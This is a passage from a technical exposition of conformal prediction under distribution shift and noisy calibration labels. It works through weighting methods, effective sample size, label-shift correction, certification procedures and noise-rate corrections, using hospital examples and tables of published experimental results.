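The proof of ordinary coverage relies on the new case being equally likely to be any of the n+1 cases. This fails under a shift, but the weights give the correct probabilities. Suppose 10% of calibration cases and 50% of deployment cases are hard, and we draw one case from each and find that one is easy and the other hard. The probability that the hard case came from calibration and the easy one from deployment is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the probability of the reverse is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The hard case is therefore the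 deployment case with probability 0.45/(0.05 + 0.45) = 0.9, which equals its normalised weight, 5/(5 + 0.556).

Likewise, if someone knows the n+1 cases but not their order, the chance that case i is the new one is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* calls this property *weighted exchangeability*. The new score then lies above the weighted 90% quantile of all n+1 scores at most 10% of the time, and replacing the unknown score with infinity can only raise that quantile.

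Reweighting requires that any input that occurs in deployment also be possible in calibration, since otherwise its likelihood ratio is infinite. When there are no ties, ordinary coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n+1), but this bound does not hold in general for weighted coverage, because a single case can hold a large share of the weight.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and co-authors tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, each with five features such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they split the data at random, fitted a linear model on a quarter of it and calibrated on another quarter, about 375 cases. From the remaining half they drew a shifted test set with more measurements that had low frequencies and a large displacement thickness (a property of the airflow). The target coverage was 90%.

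| Test data | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Ordinary | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Ordinary | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Weights estimated by a random forest | 91.0% |

Weighting restored average coverage, but coverage varied more from trial to trial than with the ordinary method and no shift. Estimating the weights increased this variation only slightly. Random forest weights sometimes gave much longer intervals than logistic regression weights, and the researchers had to keep the forest's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights.

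The test was favourable to estimation because it used only five features and the researchers had built the shift in exactly the form that logistic regression assumes.

### How much information the weighted cases hold

The extra spread arises because the threshold depends mainly on the few cases with large weights. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

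For the hospital's 1,000 cases, the numerator is 1,000² and the denominator is 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 = 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. The formula worked well in the airfoil experiment, where ordinary conformal prediction without a shift, calibrated on only as many cases as the effective sample size, gave almost the same spread of coverage as the weighted method.

The formula uses only the weights, but the spread of coverage also depends on which cases have high scores. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) derives the variance of coverage for large calibration sets and compares three shifts with the same effective sample size. At 90% coverage, the variance was 0.246/n when the deployment data concentrated on cases with high scores, 0.206/n when the weights were unrelated to the scores, and 0.114/n when the deployment data concentrated on cases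 with low scores. Ordinary calibration without a shift gives 0.09/n. A set of 1,000 cases therefore gives the same variance as about 370, 440 or 790 equally weighted cases, although the formula gives 440 for all three shifts.

The hospital is in the unfavourable situation, because the cases with large weights are also the ones the model gets wrong. With the miss rates assumed above (1% of easy cases and 19% of hard ones), Pournaderi's variance is 0.41/n. Coverage then has a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, the same as with about 220 equally weighted cases, not 360. Before the shift, the standard deviation with the original 1,000 cases was a little under one point.

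### Estimating the weights

In practice the user rarely knows the likelihood ratio. Tibshirani and co-authors estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs, which requires no labels. If the classifier gives a case probability p of coming from deployment, the case's weight is proportional to the odds p/(1−p). When the samples from the two periods are the same size, 5/6 of the hospital's hard cases come from deployment, so the odds for a hard case are 5. For an easy case the probability is 0.357 and the odds are 0.556.

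Such classifiers can do badly when there are many features. Sometimes the user knows that only the distribution of one simple feature has changed and can weight by that feature alone. In an example from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, hospital B asks hospital A for prediction intervals but will not share one sensitive yes-or-no feature of its patients. If patients with the same value of that feature have the same distribution of other features at both hospitals, hospital A needs only the share of B's patients who have the sensitive feature. It can compute the weights from that share and its own, instead of estimating a ratio of complicated distributions.

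Lei and Candès proved that errors in the weights reduce coverage by at most half the weights' mean absolute error over the calibration population, a limit that Pournaderi (2026) restates in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. Suppose the hospital's classifier underestimates the share of hard cases and gives weights of 0.667 and 4. The mean absolute error is 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so coverage can fall by up to 10 percentage points, which is the total variation distance between the true mix and a mix with 40% hard cases.

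The actual loss would be much smaller. If the threshold's miss rate is about 20 points higher on hard cases than on easy ones, getting a tenth of the mix wrong lowers coverage by about 2 points. Pournaderi proves more generally that only the part of the weight error related to the scores affects coverage. For example, a classifier's estimate of how many patients come from each postcode can be wrong without affecting coverage if postcode is unrelated to the model's errors. The choice of estimator still matters. In Pournaderi's tests with five features, logistic regression of the right form gave usable weights, but a kernel estimator, which makes no assumption about the form, did not, mainly because its largest weights were too large.

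*Doubly robust* correction adds a second model, which predicts from the input how likely the score is to fall at or below each threshold. Pournaderi credits such constructions to Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, and to Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen. To estimate coverage at a threshold, the user averages the second model's predictions over the unlabelled deployment inputs. The user then adds the weighted average, over the calibration cases, of the difference between what happened (1 if the score is at or below the threshold, 0 if not) and what the model predicted. The error in the estimate is the average of

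(estimated weight − true weight) × (true chance − predicted chance).

The error in estimated coverage is zero if either model is right, and small if both are nearly right. With the wrong weights of 0.667 and 4, suppose the second model is correct for easy cases and 3 percentage points off for hard ones. The error is then 0.1 × 1 × 0.03, or 0.3 points, instead of 2 points. But the user gives up the exact finite-sample guarantee, because the theory applies only in the limit of large samples.

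### When estimated weights do better than true ones

Pournaderi also shows that estimated weights can make coverage less variable than the true likelihood ratio does. In the hospital example, suppose the calibration set happens to contain 120 hard cases instead of 100. With the true weights, hard cases hold 55% of the total weight, although they make up 50% of new patients. If the hospital instead estimates the weights from the calibration set, it divides 50% by 12% for hard cases and 50% by 88% for the others. The resulting weights, 4.17 and 0.57, correct for the chance excess of hard cases and give them exactly half the total weight.

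The gain requires fitting the ratio on the calibration inputs themselves, not on a separate sample from the same population. It also requires a large unlabelled deployment sample, because the sampling error of a small one cancels the gain.

In a simulation with n = 2,000 calibration cases and a bell-curved input that shifted by one standard deviation, the variance of coverage, multiplied by n, was 0.734 with the true weights. With estimated weights, it was 0.714 when there were four times as many deployment inputs as calibration inputs, and 0.812 when there were a quarter as many. These differences are tiny in practice, since the standard deviation of coverage stayed between 1.89 and 2.02 points. In another simulation, the effect of estimating the weights ranged from a 10% reduction in variance with a very large deployment sample to a 69% increase with a small one.

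These results are for ratio models with a few parameters and the correct form. They suggest that estimation adds little noise if the form is right, but they don't show what happens if it is wrong.

### Too little overlap, and guarantees for one calibration set

Suppose a specialist clinic takes over the hospital's model, and 99% of its patients are hard cases, compared with 1% of the calibration cases. The weights are about 0.01 for easy cases and 99 for hard ones. Among 1,000 calibration cases, about ten are hard, and the effective sample size is about ten. For a new hard patient, the weight at infinity is 99/1,099, or 9.0% of the total. That leaves about 1% of the total weight within the 10% error allowance, which is less than the share of one hard case, so the threshold is the highest score among the ten. If the calibration set happens to contain only eight hard cases, the weight at infinity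 exceeds 10% and the prediction set contains every diagnosis. Eight or fewer occur in about a third of calibration sets. Average coverage still meets its target, partly because so many prediction sets are useless ones that contain every diagnosis.

With even less overlap, the spread of coverage shrinks more slowly as calibration data is added. Pournaderi proves that it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n only if the chi-square divergence of the shift is finite. In one example with an infinite divergence, it shrinks in proportion to 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times the data instead of four. A single calibration case with a very large weight can then move the threshold far in either direction, and normal approximations no longer hold.

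An average guarantee is of little use when coverage varies this much between calibration sets. In Pournaderi's simulations, with 2,000 cases and a 95% target, the weighted threshold gave less than 95% coverage for about half of the calibration sets. As without a shift, the remedy is to run the method at a stricter level. Pournaderi's formula for that level depends on the chi-square divergence, the largest weight, and the average weight among the fraction α of deployment cases with the largest weights.

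For the hospital, with 1,000 cases and α = δ = 0.10, the formula gives a level of 94.7% instead of 90%. Without a shift, 91.3% is enough. With 250 cases, the formula gives a level above 100%, so it can certify only the set of all diagnoses. These levels are high partly because the inequality behind the formula is conservative. A normal approximation would give about 92.6% at 1,000 cases, but it holds only for large samples.

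A large weight on a rare group does less harm to the weighted quantile than the size of the weight suggests. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and about 1% of deployment, so its weight is 21. A method by Park and colleagues keeps each calibration case with probability proportional to its weight, so that the remaining cases are a sample from the deployment population. In this example, it keeps about one case in 21. The weighted quantile uses every case, and its spread depends mainly on the average weight in the top 5% of deployment cases, which is 5.2.

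Capping the weights is another option. In this example, a cap of 1 reduces the largest weight from 21 to about 1 and adds at most one percentage point of miscoverage, so the user calibrates for a 4% error rate instead of 5%. The best cap depends on the number of calibration cases. For the weighted quantile, Pournaderi's criterion gave a cap of 5 with 2,000 cases, 10 with 5,000, and no effective cap with 20,000.

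### Weights on labels

Under label shift, the weight depends only on the label, because only the proportions of the diseases have changed. In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give each calibration case the weight q(y)/p(y), the frequency of its label in deployment divided by the frequency in calibration. The new case's label is unknown, so the method tries every candidate label and assigns that candidate's weight to a score of infinity. Each label therefore has its own threshold. With the true weights, coverage is at least 1−α.

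The deployment frequencies can be estimated without labels through the *confusion matrix*, which records how often the classifier predicts each label for cases of each true label. This is the method of Lipton and colleagues. Suppose a crude classifier predicts pneumonia whenever a patient coughs, so on labelled data it flags 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of the others. If it flags 13.5% of new patients, the new prevalence q satisfies

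0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.135,

which gives q = 5%. If the old prevalence was 0.1%, a pneumonia case now has a weight of 50 and any other case a weight of 0.95. With more labels, the user solves one such equation per label.

The estimate depends on how well the classifier separates the diseases. In this example, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the share of flagged patients changes the estimated prevalence by about 0.14 points. If the classifier flagged 12% of pneumonia patients instead of 80%, the same error would change it by 5 points.

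Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the weights on simulated data with three classes and on ratings of wine quality. In the wine test, the shares of the three classes changed from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage fell clearly short of the target without a correction, came close to it with the true weights, and fell slightly short with estimated ones. Their guarantee for estimated weights holds only in the limit of large samples.

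Separate thresholds for each label need no weights, and their guarantee is exact. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend them when there are many calibration cases per label. However, they produce larger prediction sets, and rare labels have few calibration cases. If 0.1% of 10,000 calibration patients had pneumonia, the pneumonia threshold at α = 0.10 would be the highest of about ten scores. Neither separate thresholds nor weighting is safe if the inputs for a given label change in appearance, as they did in the tests by Han and colleagues.

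### Mixtures of groups that the user cannot see

Tibshirani's method needs the likelihood ratio or a sample of deployment inputs from which to estimate it. Wang and colleagues treat a situation in which the user knows which group each calibration case belongs to but not the mixture in deployment. They train a *domain classifier*, which estimates for each new input the probability λₖ that it comes from group k. The threshold is the smallest q for which

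λ₁·m₁(q)/(n₁+1) + … + λ_K·m_K(q)/(n_K+1) ≥ 1−α,

where nₖ is the number of calibration cases in group k and mₖ(q) is how many of them score at or below q. A patient whose referral letter makes a hard case 80% likely gets a threshold that depends mostly on the old hard cases. A patient who is almost certainly easy gets a lower one.

Wang and colleagues prove coverage when the domain classifier is perfect, and also under a weaker condition called *multicalibration*, which requires its probabilities to match the true frequencies in every possible deployment mixture. Their proof has a gap because it treats a new case from group k as exchangeable with all the calibration cases from that group, even given the classifier's output for the new case. This is correct only if, within a group, the classifier's output is unrelated to the score. If images that are hard to place in a group are also hard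 to label, coverage can fall below the target.

A second version avoids the problem by averaging the classifier's probabilities over a batch of deployment inputs and using one threshold for the batch. The probabilities then need to be correct only on average for that mixture of inputs.

The tests of both versions used ImageNet photographs in 26 groups of three classes each, with 100 random mixtures and a 95% coverage target. Both versions kept coverage at about 95% on all the mixtures. Ordinary conformal prediction fell below 95% on some, and a threshold set for the worst group gave coverage far above the target.

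### Weighting by closeness to the prompt

For a language model, the groups are often unknown even in the calibration data. In that case, Wang and colleagues use similarity between prompts instead of group membership. A separate model turns each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. For each new prompt, the method keeps only the closest calibration prompts, gives closer ones more weight, and computes a weighted threshold as before.

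They applied it to detecting *hallucinations*, here meaning wrong answers to short questions. LLaMA-3-8B answered trivia questions and school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They calibrated on wrong answers only, so that the detector would catch a chosen share of them, and then varied the mix of trivia and mathematics. Over 100 mixes, both the ordinary and the similarity-based thresholds caught roughly the intended share on average, but the share caught by the ordinary threshold varied much more from mix to mix.

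The result is promising, but the test was easy, because trivia questions and mathematics problems differ so much that the nearest prompts almost always come from the right group. A gradual shift within one kind of question would be harder. Wang and colleagues give no theorem for this version, and neither of the guarantees described earlier covers it. One requires likelihood ratios between two populations, which similarity to a single prompt doesn't provide. The other, the bound by Barber and colleagues, requires weights that the user fixes before seeing the data. The method also assumes that prompts with similar meanings are about equally difficult for the model, which can fail when a small change of wording makes an easy question hard.

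### Choosing which cases to accept

Weights also help pick out the cases in a new batch that the model got right. *Conformal selection*, a method by Jin and Candès, limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected cases that the model got wrong. They extended it to covariate shift in 2023.

For each new case, the user computes a weighted p-value. The numerator is the new case's weight plus the total weight of the calibration cases that the model got wrong and that score at or below the new case. The denominator is the new case's weight plus the total weight of all calibration cases. A small p-value means that errors with such low scores were rare.

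Suppose five wrong calibration cases, two easy and three hard, score at or below a new easy case. The p-value is (0.556 + 2 × 0.556 + 3 × 5)/1,000.6, or 1.7%. Without weights it would be 6/1,001, or 0.6%, which would make the case look safer than it is.

Selecting many cases at once needs a further step. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, accepts the k smallest of the N p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/N. Its guarantee on the false discovery rate requires a kind of positive dependence among the p-values, which unweighted conformal p-values have and weighted ones may lack. Jin and Candès therefore compute a separate cut-off for each candidate, which restores the guarantee at any sample size, provided the weights are correct.

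### Certifying a threshold or refusing

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study the case where an operator requires a system to answer at least a share β of the shifted questions, with an error rate of at most α among its answers. Given a list of thresholds fixed in advance, their procedure either certifies one that meets both requirements with high probability or reports that it cannot certify any.

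Checking the error rate requires labelled calibration cases, while checking the answer rate requires unlabelled deployment questions. Each time the operator halves the gap between the requested answer rate and the highest rate the error limit allows, about four times as many labelled cases are needed. The simulations closely matched this prediction.

Effective sample size was a poor guide to the number of labels required. In one family of simulations, its rank correlation with that number was 0.026. The correlation was 0.936 for a measure that uses only the weights of the questions the system would answer. A large weight on a question the system doesn't answer has no effect on the error rate among its answers.

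Liu and colleagues audited 1,024 simulated configurations. With the true weights, the procedure certified a threshold in 583 of them, and no certificate was wrong. With estimated weights, it certified a threshold in only eight. None of those was wrong either, but eight is a small number to judge by. Among methods without the joint guarantee, weighted conformal prediction broke at least one requirement significantly often in 40 configurations, a method that ignores the answer rate did so in 108, and a method that treats estimates as exact did so in 662.

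They also tried the procedure on a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) to questions about news stories (NewsQA). It did not certify any threshold. A later analysis estimated that the highest achievable answer rate was below what the operator required, so certifying none was probably correct.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both requirements, however large the samples, so some refusals are unavoidable. Their version with estimated weights makes the problem solvable by assuming that the user has divided the inputs into cells in advance and that the weight is constant within each cell. An operator has to justify that assumption.

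### An assumption that needs labels to check

Every method in this section assumes that one particular kind of shift occurred and no other. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this.

The choice of assumption can change the weights greatly. In the cough example, a cold winter and an outbreak produce identical unlabelled records. If the cause is the winter, a coughing patient gets a weight of 1.34 whatever the diagnosis, but if it is the outbreak, a pneumonia patient gets a weight of 50.

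Reweighting can also fail when the weights are perfect, because we can't tell from the inputs whether new hard cases are harder than old ones. If the hospital's new threshold misses 39% of the new hard cases instead of 19%, the error rate is 20% instead of 10%.

One reply is that the user often knows why the data changed. For example, if a hospital accepts more referrals under a rule that uses only recorded features, and the referring doctors also use only those features, the result is covariate shift. A more cautious reply is to add a worst-case budget for any shift the weights don't correct, as Ai and Ren do.

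A small labelled sample from deployment can be used to check the reweighting directly. Pournaderi proposes comparing the weighted distribution of the old scores with the distribution of the new scores. If the assumptions hold, the two should agree up to chance. A clear difference means that the weights are wrong or that the relation between input and label has changed. Agreement doesn't rule out either problem, because the test can't detect a change that doesn't affect the scores, but such a change doesn't affect coverage either.

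Because the test checks for differences anywhere in the distribution, it is not very sensitive. With 100 new labels, it reliably detects only gaps larger than about 14 points. Counting the errors at the chosen threshold is more sensitive for the hospital's purpose. A sample of 100 cases has 16 or more errors about 87% of the time if the true error rate is 20%, compared with about 4% of the time if it is 10%.

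The hospital could also use the same labels in place of the old calibration set. With 99 fresh cases, coverage has a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 2 points for the 1,000 reweighted old cases if the assumption is true. About 220 fresh cases would also give 2 points, without the assumption. Reweighting is therefore most useful when new labels are very expensive or arrive late, for example when a diagnosis takes months to confirm. If the hospital can afford a few hundred labels, it can calibrate on them directly.

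## When the calibration labels are wrong

By calibrating on a few hundred fresh diagnoses, the hospital avoids guessing how its patients have changed, but it still relies on those diagnoses being right. Wrong labels are a distribution shift on the calibration side. The calibration patients resemble the new ones, but some of their recorded diagnoses are wrong, so the relation between input and label differs, as it does under concept shift. Even heavily used datasets contain such errors. An analysis of ten of them, cited in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Romano, 2023), found that 3.4% of labels were wrong on average, and 6% in ImageNet.

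Calibration on such data still guarantees something: about 90% of prediction sets contain the diagnosis that the same labeller would record. Coverage of the true diagnosis can be higher or lower. A wrong label causes a *false miss* if the set contains the true diagnosis but not the recorded one, and a *hidden miss* if it contains the recorded diagnosis but not the true one. Therefore

true coverage = recorded coverage + share of false misses − share of hidden misses.

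Recorded coverage and true coverage can differ only on cases with a wrong label, so if 5% of labels are wrong and recorded coverage is 90%, true coverage lies between 85% and 95%. Calibrating at α = 0.05 instead of 0.10 would therefore guarantee 90% true coverage whatever the errors look like, just as it does for a total variation budget of 0.05. To justify a less strict level, the hospital has to know whether the prediction sets more often miss only the true label or only the recorded one.

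### Random errors make the sets too large

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argue that users can normally ignore label errors. A randomly recorded label usually fits the model's predictions poorly, so it has a high score. High scores raise the threshold and make the prediction sets larger than necessary. If a recorded label is no more likely than a true one to score at or below any given threshold, the sets cover the true label with probability at least 1−α.

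In classification, coverage holds if the label errors make the label probabilities for each input more equal without changing their order, and each prediction set contains the most likely labels. In regression, coverage holds if the label errors are symmetric around zero, the true values for a given input follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, and the prediction interval contains the median of that distribution.

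Einbinder and colleagues tested the claim on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images in ten categories, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated on one annotator's label per image and treated the majority vote as correct. The single annotator differed from the majority on about 5% of images, and coverage of the majority label was about 93% instead of 90%. Prediction sets that contained the majority label but not the annotator's were therefore more common than the reverse, by about three percentage points. If the errors had been spread evenly over the categories, coverage would have been between 94% and 95%. The difference probably arises because people tend to confuse similar categories. Someone who mislabels a cat is more likely to write "dog" than "ship", and the model's prediction set may contain "dog" too.

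The final version of *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) adds a test on images that each have several correct labels. Individual annotators missed or wrongly added about 1.75 labels per image on average. A threshold set using these flawed labels for 105 of the images still kept the share of missed objects within its limit on 40,000 images with clean labels.

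The exceptions can arise from ordinary labelling mistakes, although both versions call them "adversarial". In a simulation with 5% label errors, coverage fell when the labeller recorded cases of the rarest class as the most common one, as a doctor might mark a few abnormal scans as normal. In another simulation, the labeller moved each numerical value up to halfway towards the average. The recorded values then varied less than the true ones, so the model's errors looked small and the intervals were too narrow. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that whenever label errors change the distribution of labels, some score function gives lower coverage than it would with clean labels.

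The 2022 version concluded that corrections are unnecessary except for pathological data or errors. The 2024 version limits the claim to "dispersive" errors, meaning those that make the labels more variable.

### Errors that lower coverage

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, calculate how far label errors move coverage and in which direction. They set a separate threshold for each label. A label's *coverage inflation factor* is the share of cases truly having that label that score at or below the threshold, minus the same share among cases recorded under it. The factor can be negative. Coverage of the cases that truly have the label is at least 1−α plus the factor's expected value, and at most 1/(m+1) above that sum, where m is the number of calibration cases recorded under the label. The result requires no assumption about how the errors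 arise.

Suppose 80% of the patients recorded as having pneumonia have it, the other 20% have bronchitis, and the threshold covers 90% of the whole group. If the threshold covers half of the bronchitis patients, it must cover every pneumonia patient, because 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Coverage of the pneumonia patients is then 10 points higher than coverage of the whole group. If the threshold covers 98% of the bronchitis patients, it covers 88% of the pneumonia patients, which is 2 points lower than coverage of the whole group.

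If the labeller's mistakes depend only on the true disease, the bronchitis patients in the pneumonia group are a random sample of all bronchitis patients. A reasonable model gives them higher pneumonia scores than it gives real pneumonia patients, so the factor is positive. It can be negative if the labeller mislabels bronchitis patients whose scans look like pneumonia, since the model is likely to misread the same scans.

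### A correction for uniform noise

Under *uniform noise*, a share η of the labels is replaced by labels drawn at random from all K classes. Data curators sometimes add such noise deliberately to protect privacy, and then they know η. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, derive the correction from the fact that a random label falls inside a prediction set with probability equal to the set's share of all classes. Writing s for that share, averaged over the sets, gives

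recorded coverage = (1−η) × true coverage + η × s,

and therefore

true coverage = (recorded coverage − η × s) / (1−η).

Suppose η is 10%, there are 100 classes, and the sets contain five classes on average, so s = 0.05. Of 1,000 calibration cases, 100 have random labels, and about five of those labels fall inside their sets by chance. If the sets contain 900 of the recorded labels, they contain about 895 of the 900 untouched ones. True coverage is then about 895/900, or 99.4%.

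To use the correction, the user computes recorded coverage and average set size at each candidate threshold, then takes the smallest threshold at which the estimated true coverage reaches 90%. If the sets at that threshold contain two classes on average, recorded coverage is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 2% = 81.2%, so the threshold is the 81st percentile of the recorded scores rather than the 90th.

Under uniform noise, the formula puts true coverage below recorded coverage only if s is larger than recorded coverage. With 100 classes and a 90% target, the sets would have to contain more than 90 classes on average. Even for an untrained model, whose scores are unrelated to the labels, s would only equal recorded coverage. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives the same condition for thresholds that change during use.

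The excess caution becomes severe when η is larger than α. If 20% of labels are random and recorded coverage has to be 90%, covering every untouched label gives only 80%. The remaining ten points have to come from random labels, so the sets must contain half of all classes. Penso and colleagues measured this case, and the table gives their average set sizes, with true coverage in brackets.

| Dataset | Classes | Clean labels | Noisy labels, uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, with safety margin |
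|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 (90.0%) | 5.1 (99.9%) | 1.1 (90.1%) | 1.3 (94.4%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6.5 (90.0%) | 50.5 (99.8%) | 6.4 (89.9%) | 9.0 (93.0%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14.9 (90.0%) | 99.7 (99.7%) | 14.0 (89.4%) | 22.6 (93.7%) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16.6 (90.0%) | 502.6 (99.9%) | 16.7 (90.0%) | 20.9 (91.9%) |

The uncorrected thresholds are valid, as Einbinder and colleagues predicted, but they produce a list of 500 possible classes, which is too long to be useful. More calibration data would not shorten it.

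*A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (Penso and Goldberger, 2024) describes an earlier method, which replaces each recorded label's score with a blend of that score and the average score over all labels. On four medical image datasets with 7 to 11 classes and η = 20%, the method reduced the average set size from 5.1–6.7 diagnoses to 3.9–5.2, compared with 3.5–4.3 for clean labels. Coverage was still two to five points above the 90% target, because the blend estimates each case's expected score, and a percentile of expected scores differs from the same percentile of true scores.

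### The price of a guarantee, and errors with a pattern

The plain correction came within about half a point of its target in every row of the table, but it is an estimate. Guaranteeing coverage with a finite calibration set requires adding a safety margin to the target. The margin that Penso and colleagues use does not depend on the number of classes. On ImageNet, with 25,000 calibration cases and η = 20%, it was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 46.6 for the margin from Sesia and colleagues and 17.7 for one from Clarkson and colleagues. Adding either of the larger margins to a 90% target gives more than 100%, so those methods returned all 1,000 classes.

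The margins are not strictly comparable, because the larger ones come with guarantees that hold on average, while the smaller one comes with a guarantee that holds for all but 0.1% of calibration sets. Penso and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller margin's advantage is specific to uniform noise.

When some labeling errors are more common than others, the user needs a *noise matrix*, whose entry in row i and column j is the chance that a case of class i gets the recorded label j. Computing the corrected estimate takes four steps.

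1. For each pair of labels, find the share of calibration cases that have the recorded label i and a prediction set containing label ℓ. Arrange these shares in a table, with one row for each ℓ and one column for each i.
2. Invert the noise matrix.
3. Multiply the table by the inverse, which undoes the mixing of true labels.
4. Add up the diagonal entries of the result to get the estimated true coverage.

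A matrix for 1,000 classes has a million entries, while ImageNet's 25,000 calibration cases provide only about 25 per class.

Sesia and colleagues estimate the matrix by running the same classifier on a small sample with clean labels and a larger sample with noisy labels, then comparing its predictions for each label. This resembles the way Lipton and colleagues estimate disease prevalence from a confusion matrix. In simulations, treating the estimated noise rate as exact worked nearly as well as knowing the true rate. A more rigorous version that allows for uncertainty in the estimate gave clearly smaller sets than ordinary calibration only when there were many clean labels.

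They also applied the correction to CIFAR-10H, where about 4.6% of the labels were wrong. They assumed uniform noise, although human mistakes are not uniform. Coverage stayed valid, and the prediction sets became smaller than the uncorrected ones as the calibration set grew from 500 to 9,500 images. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reports that repairing the labels in the same data before calibrating also gave smaller sets than using the raw labels, at every calibration size.

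Both the uniform correction and the matrix correction assume that a labeller's mistakes depend only on the true label, not on how confusing the case is. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) instead builds on a method that uses *privileged information*, meaning facts recorded for the calibration cases but not for new ones, such as the annotator's experience. These facts help only to the extent that they explain which labels are wrong.

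### A misjudged noise rate

Underestimating the noise is safer than overestimating it. Suppose the true noise rate is 10% and the sets contain about five of 100 classes. A user who assumes 5% corrects for too little noise and gets true coverage of about 94.7%, while a user who assumes 15% lowers the threshold too far and gets about 85.3%.

Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer (2025) measured this effect in *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise*, using models that predict a person's age from a medical image. They added normally distributed errors to the calibration ages, with a standard deviation one-fifth that of the true ages, and set a 90% coverage target.

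| Assumed size of the errors | Coverage on chest X-rays | Coverage on hand X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| 0.15 | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.20 (correct) | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.5% | 89.7% |

Misestimating the label errors by a quarter changed coverage by at most two percentage points. The test was favourable to the method because the added errors had exactly the form it assumes.

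Experts can estimate the noise rate by checking a random sample of labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, a sample of 100 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and a 3-point error in the estimate shifts coverage by nearly 3 points. But the hospital could calibrate directly on those 100 expert labels with about the same precision, so the correction gains little for a single threshold. Sesia and colleagues recommend the correction when there are too few clean labels to set a separate threshold for every class.

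### Mistakes that labeller and model share

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. The labeller makes the same mistake on half of those and is right everywhere else. The measured error rate on the calibration set is then 5%, because every shared mistake is counted as correct.

Only 5% of the labels are wrong, about the same share as in the CIFAR-10H experiment, where label errors made the sets too cautious. If the labeller had instead been wrong on a random 5% of cases, with many classes to choose from, the measured error rate on the calibration set would have been about 14.5%. The share of wrong labels is therefore of little use for predicting whether the sets will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

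A larger calibration set doesn't help. With 1,000 cases and about 50 visible errors, an exact binomial bound at δ = 0.10 puts the error rate below about 6%. With 10,000 cases, the bound tightens to about 5.3%, but the true rate is still 10%.

The uniform correction makes the error estimate worse. If the user correctly measures that 5% of labels are wrong but assumes the errors are random, the formula attributes all the visible errors to the labeller, and the model's estimated error rate is then close to zero.

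Mistakes shared by the system and the labels can distort selective risk even more. Suppose the system answers 500 of 1,000 questions, including all 50 on which it shares the label's mistake, and withholds its other 50 wrong answers. Measured against the calibration labels, its selective risk is 0%, but its true selective risk is 10%.

Einbinder and colleagues (2022) say that simulated label errors designed to reduce coverage strongly are unlikely to occur without a malicious attacker. But mistakes shared by the labeller and the model have the same effect without an attacker. They can arise whenever both find the same cases misleading, or when the model learned from that labeller's earlier labels.

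Checking labels only where the model and the labeller disagree cannot reveal mistakes they share, and it can make the estimate of the error rate less accurate. Suppose the model is wrong in 10% of cases and the labeller makes the same mistake in half of them. If the labeller also mislabels another 5% of all cases, which the model gets right, the measured error rate is 10%, which happens to match the true rate. Correcting the disagreements lowers the measured rate to 5%.

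The hospital therefore has to check cases where the model and labeller agree. In the original example they agree on 95% of cases, and about 5.3% of those shared answers are wrong. A random sample of 100 agreed cases would contain about five shared mistakes, with a 0.4% chance of containing none. The checker must not be prone to the same mistakes. If the check shows that at most 5% of all labels are shared mistakes, calibrating at 5% keeps the true error rate within 10%.

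### Labels from rules and AI judges

Automatic labeling rules err in predictable directions. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied whether an AI judge's calibration carries over from one task to another, using such rules to label answers on eight tasks. They ran unit tests on code, and for mathematics problems they checked whether the last number in the answer matched the correct one. Unit tests usually accept correct code but can also accept code with faults they don't test for, so they tend to miss errors. Matching the last number rejects a correct answer if another number follows it, which makes calibration too cautious.

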